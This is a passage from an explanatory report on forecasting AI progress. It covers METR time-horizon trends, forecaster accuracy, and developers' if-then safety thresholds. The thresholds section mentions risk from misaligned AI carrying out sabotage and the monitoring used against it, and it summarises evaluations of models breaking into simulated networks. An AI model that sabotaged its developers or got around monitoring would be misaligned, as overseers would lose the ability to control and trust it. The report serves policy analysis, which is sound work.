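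For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success on a 12-minute task, 20 percent on a five-hour task and 14 percent on an eight-hour task. Real models showed a similar pattern, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. The shorter figure is the relevant one for someone who needs an agent to be right four times out of five.

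The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

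### Extending the trend

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If growth continues at a steady rate, the horizon after *t* months will be

H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where H₀ is the horizon today and *d* is the doubling time in months. Starting from one hour, 24 months of growth gives 2^(24/7), or about 11 hours, if *d* is 7. If *d* is 4, there are six doublings and the answer is 64 hours.

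A three-month difference in the doubling time therefore changes the projection almost sixfold, and the doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks to 228, gives three estimates. The last column applies each estimate to a horizon that starts at one hour.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
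|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 13 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 48 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | About 300 hours |

The longest series has the most data, but it is misleading if progress has accelerated. The shortest is more relevant to the present, but it includes so few models that one or two unusual results can change the slope. Trend extrapolation therefore depends partly on the forecaster's judgment about which series to use.

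METR's newest estimates are in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching that length from a 40-hour week takes about two more doublings, which at the current pace would happen by mid-2027.

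People who adjusted the trend upward have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising this estimate to a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had put a new model at around 12 hours, up from 5, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low. The working-week horizon METR measured is near the top of Cotra's range, although METR used a different set of tasks.

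These recent figures are all imprecise. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In the version with 228 tasks, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Faisal reports that most human times in the November update are also estimates. The figures also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

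Errors like these may change a projection only slightly if they affect all models alike. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift a projected date by about four months.

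A more worrying problem would be if the same proportional increase in task length did not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, in early 2025, was about an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them may have come from crossing this easier range. Growth since then can't be explained this way, because the leading models were already past that range.

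The formula also leaves out what causes the growth. Growth could slow if developers ran short of computing power, or speed up if AI did more of the research. METR found that AI was doing more of the research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike the work in most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have answers that a computer can check. Even within programming, familiarity with the code greatly affects how long a task takes. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a "five-hour" task might take a colleague who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

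Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's staff scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below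 it.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026, cited in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). That suggests a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on the company's own research, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Hong tested six leading models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

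In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly misleading. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and calculates that METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful because Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability, and because some of the tasks that staff gave the agents may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, an agent that solved all the others would score 75 percent and would have no 80 percent horizon.

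How much this matters depends on the forecast. Breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, so METR's trend is a reasonable guide to when agents will manage longer attacks. It is a poor guide to when they could run a hospital department, where success is harder to test.

### Asking people for probabilities

Many important questions have no trend to extend. Forecasters can still give a probability if the question is precise enough to settle later. For example, they can ask "Will an AI system win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" instead of "Will AI get good at mathematics?", which is too vague. For a quantity, such as a test score, forecasters usually give a median and a range.

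The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament of this kind from June to October 2022. The institute reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accuracy and, to encourage participants to share what they knew, also rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

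Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Repeated surveys can track how the same people change their minds over a longer period than a single tournament can.

Organizers then combine the answers. If five forecasters give an event probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 10 percent and the mean is 19.4 percent. The median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the others, which helps if the forecaster who gave it was careless but hurts if they knew something the others didn't.

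Once the outcome is known, organizers can score the forecasts. The Brier score for one yes-or-no event is

B = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10 percent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.25.

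Forecasters get the best average Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 10 percent chance, a forecaster who says 10 percent scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on average, while one who says 50 percent scores 0.25. The first forecaster still scores 0.81 when the event happens, so it takes many questions to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

The method of combining forecasts also affects the score. If the event in the earlier example happens, the five people's scores average 0.69, their mean forecast scores 0.65, and their median forecast scores worst, at 0.81. If the event doesn't happen, the median scores best. Because the score squares each forecast's error, the mean forecast can never score worse than the individuals do on average, but the median can.

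Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise.

Distant questions are difficult to score. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the panelists estimate the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that it exists. This avoids having to appoint a judge now, but it is easy to mistake a forecast of how people will vote for a forecast of what will happen. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out this kind of error in the interpretation of another question, and the institute revised its report.

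### How accurate the forecasts have been

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
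| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' figures would have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored a better 0.25, but it would have done badly elsewhere in the tournament because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

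Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute notes that the questions favored these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities. Trend extrapolation therefore belongs in any forecast where a trend exists, and a forecaster who departs from it should have a reason.

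The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. A forecast of 2.3 percent for the Olympiad gold scores 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. By the end of 2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The errors on the four tests were large and in the same direction, but the tests are not independent evidence, because much the same advance in language models raised the scores on all of them. No single miss proves that the forecasters reasoned badly.

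It is unclear whether people who forecast the near future well are also better guides to the distant future. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on the risk of human extinction or other long-term catastrophes, so the results give little help in choosing between an expert who finds AI extremely dangerous and a superforecaster who doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's more recent views. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050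 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving.

The panel also forecast METR's 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours in April. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. The panel's forecast therefore matched the long-run trend, although METR had already measured faster growth since 2023.

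If the 80 percent horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, METR's 50 percent horizon of a working week corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. The median expert had expected a horizon of eight hours around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2028. This comparison is only rough because METR's new tasks differ from the ones the panel had in mind.

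### From what AI can do to what it does to people

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since acknowledged that he spoke too broadly and said he was referring to image analysis.

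The remark combined a forecast about software with a forecast about employment. Programs did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but the five-year date was too early for the full range of images that radiologists read. Even a correct date would not have been enough to predict the number of jobs, which also depends on factors that METR's horizon does not measure. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, hospitals and insurers decide who may sign a report, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans.

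In a prominent forecast in May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. Employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, as Amodei expected, but by far less than half, and Denmark has seen almost no effect.

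Nobody can give Amodei's warning a Brier score, because he said "could" instead of giving a probability and because people disagree about which jobs are entry-level. The 2022 tournament had better-defined questions, in which forecasters predicted labor force participation across rich countries and software's share of the American economy. Both questions resolve in 2030.

Hinton's mistake and the Olympiad forecasts suggest that people underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects. A plausible reason is that capabilities have grown exponentially, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth, while effects depend on the slow changes in organizations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But few cases are available to test whether this pattern holds.

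| Forecast | About | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI tests in the 2022 tournament | Capability | Too low |
| Cotra's horizon for the end of 2026 | Capability | Too low |
| The expert panel's horizon for the end of 2026 | Capability | Probably too low |
| Software-repair score in *AI 2027* | Capability | Too high |
| Hinton on radiologists | Effect | Too high |
| Inevitable filter bubbles | Effect | Too high |
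| Leading company's revenue in *AI 2027* | Effect | Slightly too low |
| Amodei on entry-level jobs | Effect | Not yet known |

Each side has an exception, and the rest of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra and the panel forecast the same measurements in the same year, so the first three rows contain perhaps two separate surprises. Even four unrelated errors would all be in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The table includes the failed forecasts of effects because they are famous, and a roughly correct forecast about jobs would attract little attention. Some warnings may also have led people to prevent the predicted effects.

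The tournament's climate questions fit the pattern, though they are limited evidence because they are not about AI. Participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both outcomes depended on companies building expensive plants, so these forecasts resemble forecasts of AI's effects more than forecasts of a test score.

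About half a dozen cases are too few to tell whether forecasters tend to expect AI capabilities too late and their effects too early, so planners have little basis for adjusting every forecast to correct for such errors. A proper test would ask the same people, on the same day, when software will match a radiologist on a defined set of scans and how many radiologists will have jobs that year, then repeat the questions for several dozen occupations.

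## Setting warning tests and thresholds in advance

Planners can decide now what to do when an AI system gains a dangerous ability, even if they can't predict when that will happen. An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. A village beside a river does much the same with a flood gauge. The villagers don't need to know when the water will rise, as long as someone reads the gauge and everyone has agreed on the level at which to move the cars. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes tests used to trigger precautions in this way as "tripwires rather than forecasts".

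Suppose a bank identifies customers on the telephone by their voices and worries about software that imitates people. It first specifies the capability it is worried about, which is passing the bank's voice check using a short recording of the customer. Every two months, its staff make 100 attempts with the best software on sale. The bank decides that a success rate of 20 percent would be intolerable, and sets a warning level some way below that. If the software reaches the warning level, the bank will add a second check through its phone app. The head of fraud prevention makes the decision, and the sales department can't overrule it.

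In AI, the idea goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which proposed that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, test separately whether a model tends to use them harmfully, and use the results in decisions about training and release. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) described the general form of a commitment to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. In one example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. People can accept this commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty.

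### How far below the danger level

A precaution takes time to prepare, so the bank has to start before the danger arrives. Suppose the software's success rate doubles every 4 months, the bank tests every 2 months, and the second check takes 8 months to build. In the worst case, the software passes the warning level the day after a test. The bank loses 2 months before the next test and then needs 8 more to build, which makes 10 months, or two and a half doublings. In general,

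danger level / warning level = 2^((*i* + *b*)/*d*),

where *i* is the interval between tests, *b* is the time needed to build the precaution, and *d* is the doubling time. Here the ratio is 2^(10/4), or about 5.7, so a danger level of 20 percent calls for a warning level of about 3.5 percent. The software reaches 3.5 percent just after one test, the next test finds 5 percent, and the second check is ready as the success rate reaches 20 percent.

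| Changed assumption | Danger level divided by warning level | The bank's warning level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| The bank tests every 6 months | 11.3 | 1.8% |
| The second check takes 16 months to build | 22.6 | 0.9% |
| The success rate doubles every 2 months | 32 | 0.6% |
| The bank builds the check now and only has to switch it on | 1.4 | 14% |

Doing the slow work early helps most, but the bank then pays for a check it may never need. A very low warning level is also a problem, because 100 attempts can't reliably detect a success rate of 0.6 percent. Even in the original case, if the true rate is 5 percent when the bank tests, fewer than 4 of the 100 attempts will succeed about one time in four, and the bank will then do nothing for another two months.

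An if-then commitment therefore still requires some forecasting. The bank has to assume a rate of growth, even though it needn't predict the date on which the software becomes dangerous. If the doubling time falls to 2 months after the bank has fixed its warning level at 3.5 percent, the software becomes dangerous 5 months after reaching that level instead of 10. Up to 2 of those months can pass before the next test, which leaves as little as 3 months for an 8-month job.

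Anthropic ran into this difficulty early. Its first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In a review of the policy's first year, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but with the bank's other numbers, the longer interval would raise the necessary ratio from 6.7 to 11.3.

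The review also found that some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. If a test shows only half of what a model can do, the developer has to halve the warning level.

### What developers promise in late 2026

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind and that eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. California, New York and the EU have since built on these frameworks in their laws. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

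Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain its existing filters, access controls and security |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection |
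| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research | Replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Log and analyze all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports that an outsider reviews |

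For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry. At the last threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund report that the new policy drops this commitment, and that Karnofsky led the rewrite. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and noted that Anthropic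 had always been free to revise the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and the old policy had an escape clause. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections. Their case for honesty is persuasive, since a promise nobody expects a company to keep gives little protection. But the change removes much of what the if-then commitment required once a threshold was crossed. Crossing one now mainly obliges Anthropic to report more and to work toward goals it has set itself.

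### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research got its first serious test in November 2026. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

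Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its public share sale after determining that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account developed. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold by itself, but that the company was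 uncertain.

Counting expectations is useful because measurements of past progress lag behind changes in its rate. Suppose the rate of progress doubles today, and a company measures progress over the previous twelve months. After six months, its measurement covers half a year at the old rate and half at the new one, so it shows progress at 1.5 times the old rate. It won't show the full doubling until a year has passed, by which time the models in the policy's example will have improved 81-fold.

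The evidence was also close to the threshold. After examining Anthropic's research for eleven weeks from August to October, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the main measurement, an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

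Whether those numbers meet the threshold of 2 depends on a rule the policy doesn't state. If the best estimate has to reach 2, 1.9 is too low. If Anthropic has to be confident that the rate is above 2, the evidence falls well short. If the company has to act unless it can rule out a rate of 2, it should have acted already. The last rule makes the most sense for a warning level, because the purpose is to start early. OpenAI applied this rule to cybersecurity when it strengthened its safeguards for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out the Critical level.

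Well-informed readers did disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version also called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2 overall, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. By November,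 Cotra had read METR's assessment and concluded that the threshold had been crossed, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Declaring the threshold met before the measurements were conclusive was therefore reasonable, and more anticipatory than waiting. But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

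A company that declares its progress has doubled in speed needs to recalculate every warning level, because each is based on an assumed doubling time.

### How much warning a test gives

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

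AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an error in the setup gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't mean that they could break into any company. AISI's simulations have generally lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. But this network was hardened, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

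A test that goes from "never" to "always" between one model and the next gives no warning. Long tasks are prone to such jumps because one failure can ruin the whole attempt. If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a 32-step task, it finishes the task about 3 percent of the time (0.9³²). At 98 percent per step it finishes about half the time, and at 99.5 percent it finishes about 85 percent of the time. Real models can retry a step and real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability per step can still take a model from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it.

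Partial scores give earlier warning. An attack on one of AISI's smaller and weaker networks takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model was already averaging 16, but would have been recorded as a failure if only finished attacks counted.

Outside tests of the two OpenAI generations show the same thing. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

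| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 times |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% | 2 times |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 times |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% | None |
| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% | 2.2 times |

The newer model roughly doubled the older one's score on most of these tests. Even the largest increase is smaller than the bank's ratio of 5.7, so GPT-5.6 Sol or an earlier model would have reached a warning level set at GPT-6 Astra's score divided by 5.7 on any of them. This calculation can't be done for a score that stays at zero, as it did on AISI's hardest network and still does on the elite challenges. So good warning tests need tasks that current models sometimes complete, and their designers have to keep adding harder ones.

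The people who have to prepare also need to hear the warning. OpenAI could act on its own early results, but a hospital mostly has to rely on published ones. If the hospital had treated Mythos Preview's success in April as its signal, it would have had at most eight months before AISI reported the December result. The bank needs eight months to build its second check, so the same schedule would leave it no time for budget delays.

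### The forecasting duty in the EU's code

A warning level depends on a rate of growth, so regulators have reason to ask developers what rate they expect. The EU asks them in the Safety and Security chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs the code divides each serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the precautions each tier would require. It must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

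Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, and a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets them. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

The estimate is useful because a regulator can compare it with how long the precautions will take. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 6 to 12 months but needs 18 months to improve its security, the regulator can see the problem while there is still time to act. With a simple threshold, the regulator would discover the problem only after the company had crossed it.

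Two features weaken the duty. Developers must give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders may therefore never be able to check how accurate the forecasts were. Developers also normally have to reassess their frameworks only once a year, and a capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time.

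### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Critics of if-then commitments often complain that the thresholds are vague, and Anthropic largely agrees. It writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. Instead it asks for a "strong case" for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good case. Mengesha and colleagues find that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

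Better tests would help, but measurement is becoming harder. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the report of the same name, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models were now scoring almost perfectly on its best tests. Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

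A vague threshold is also easy to move. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had to make a special safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the threshold with the higher one about the pace of progress. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its determination did not require one. But a threshold does not really bind a company that can redefine it just as its models approach it.

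The more expensive the precaution, the stronger the incentive to do so. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for the rewrite, saying that a threshold that triggered a very expensive measure or a pause encouraged the company not to declare that it had been met. The events of November fit that explanation, since Anthropic declared a threshold met after making the consequences milder. They also fit the simpler explanation that Anthropic disclosed the decision because companies selling shares can face lawsuits if they leave out important risks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

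Outside review is the obvious remedy and has already made a difference. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticized the company's reliance on a small staff survey. The later dispute over the 1.97 figure became public only because METR could see the private report. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

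Yet Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. It would be stronger if someone other than the developer decided whether a threshold had been crossed, just as the bank kept that decision away from its sales department. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

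### Dangers that nobody tests for

An if-then commitment covers only the dangers its writers specify. Before 2020, the UK's national risk register ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not account for a disease spread by people without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

AI developers have left gaps of this kind. Williams and Freund point out that when Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, it removed, without explanation, the references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company's August report still left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic says that it manages other risks through other policies. Even so, its framework has no threshold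 for an ability that puts an OpenAI model at the highest level of OpenAI's framework.

Precautions can also fail unnoticed. The same August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had identified that danger, set a threshold and chosen a precaution, but it had no regular test of the precaution.

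A common list of dangers would close some of the gaps. The EU's code requires signatories to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior instead of checking for a known ability. Such testing can reveal dangers to add to the list, though it can't trigger a precaution unless someone has already chosen one.

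Real incidents can also serve as triggers. In the framework that Xavier proposes for public bodies, a pattern of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or a suspension, even if no test had predicted the problem. This is partly reactive, because somebody has to be harmed or nearly harmed first. But a body that has agreed on its response beforehand can act after a few complaints about a benefits chatbot, rather than letting more accumulate while it decides who is responsible.

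## Acting on foresight: design, release, rules and preparedness

People who foresee a harm can change the product, hold back its release, slow the research behind it, write a rule, or prepare for the damage. Different people control each of these. Only a developer can change what its model learns, but a health ministry can prepare for an AI-assisted attack on hospitals without any developer's cooperation.

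### Changing the product

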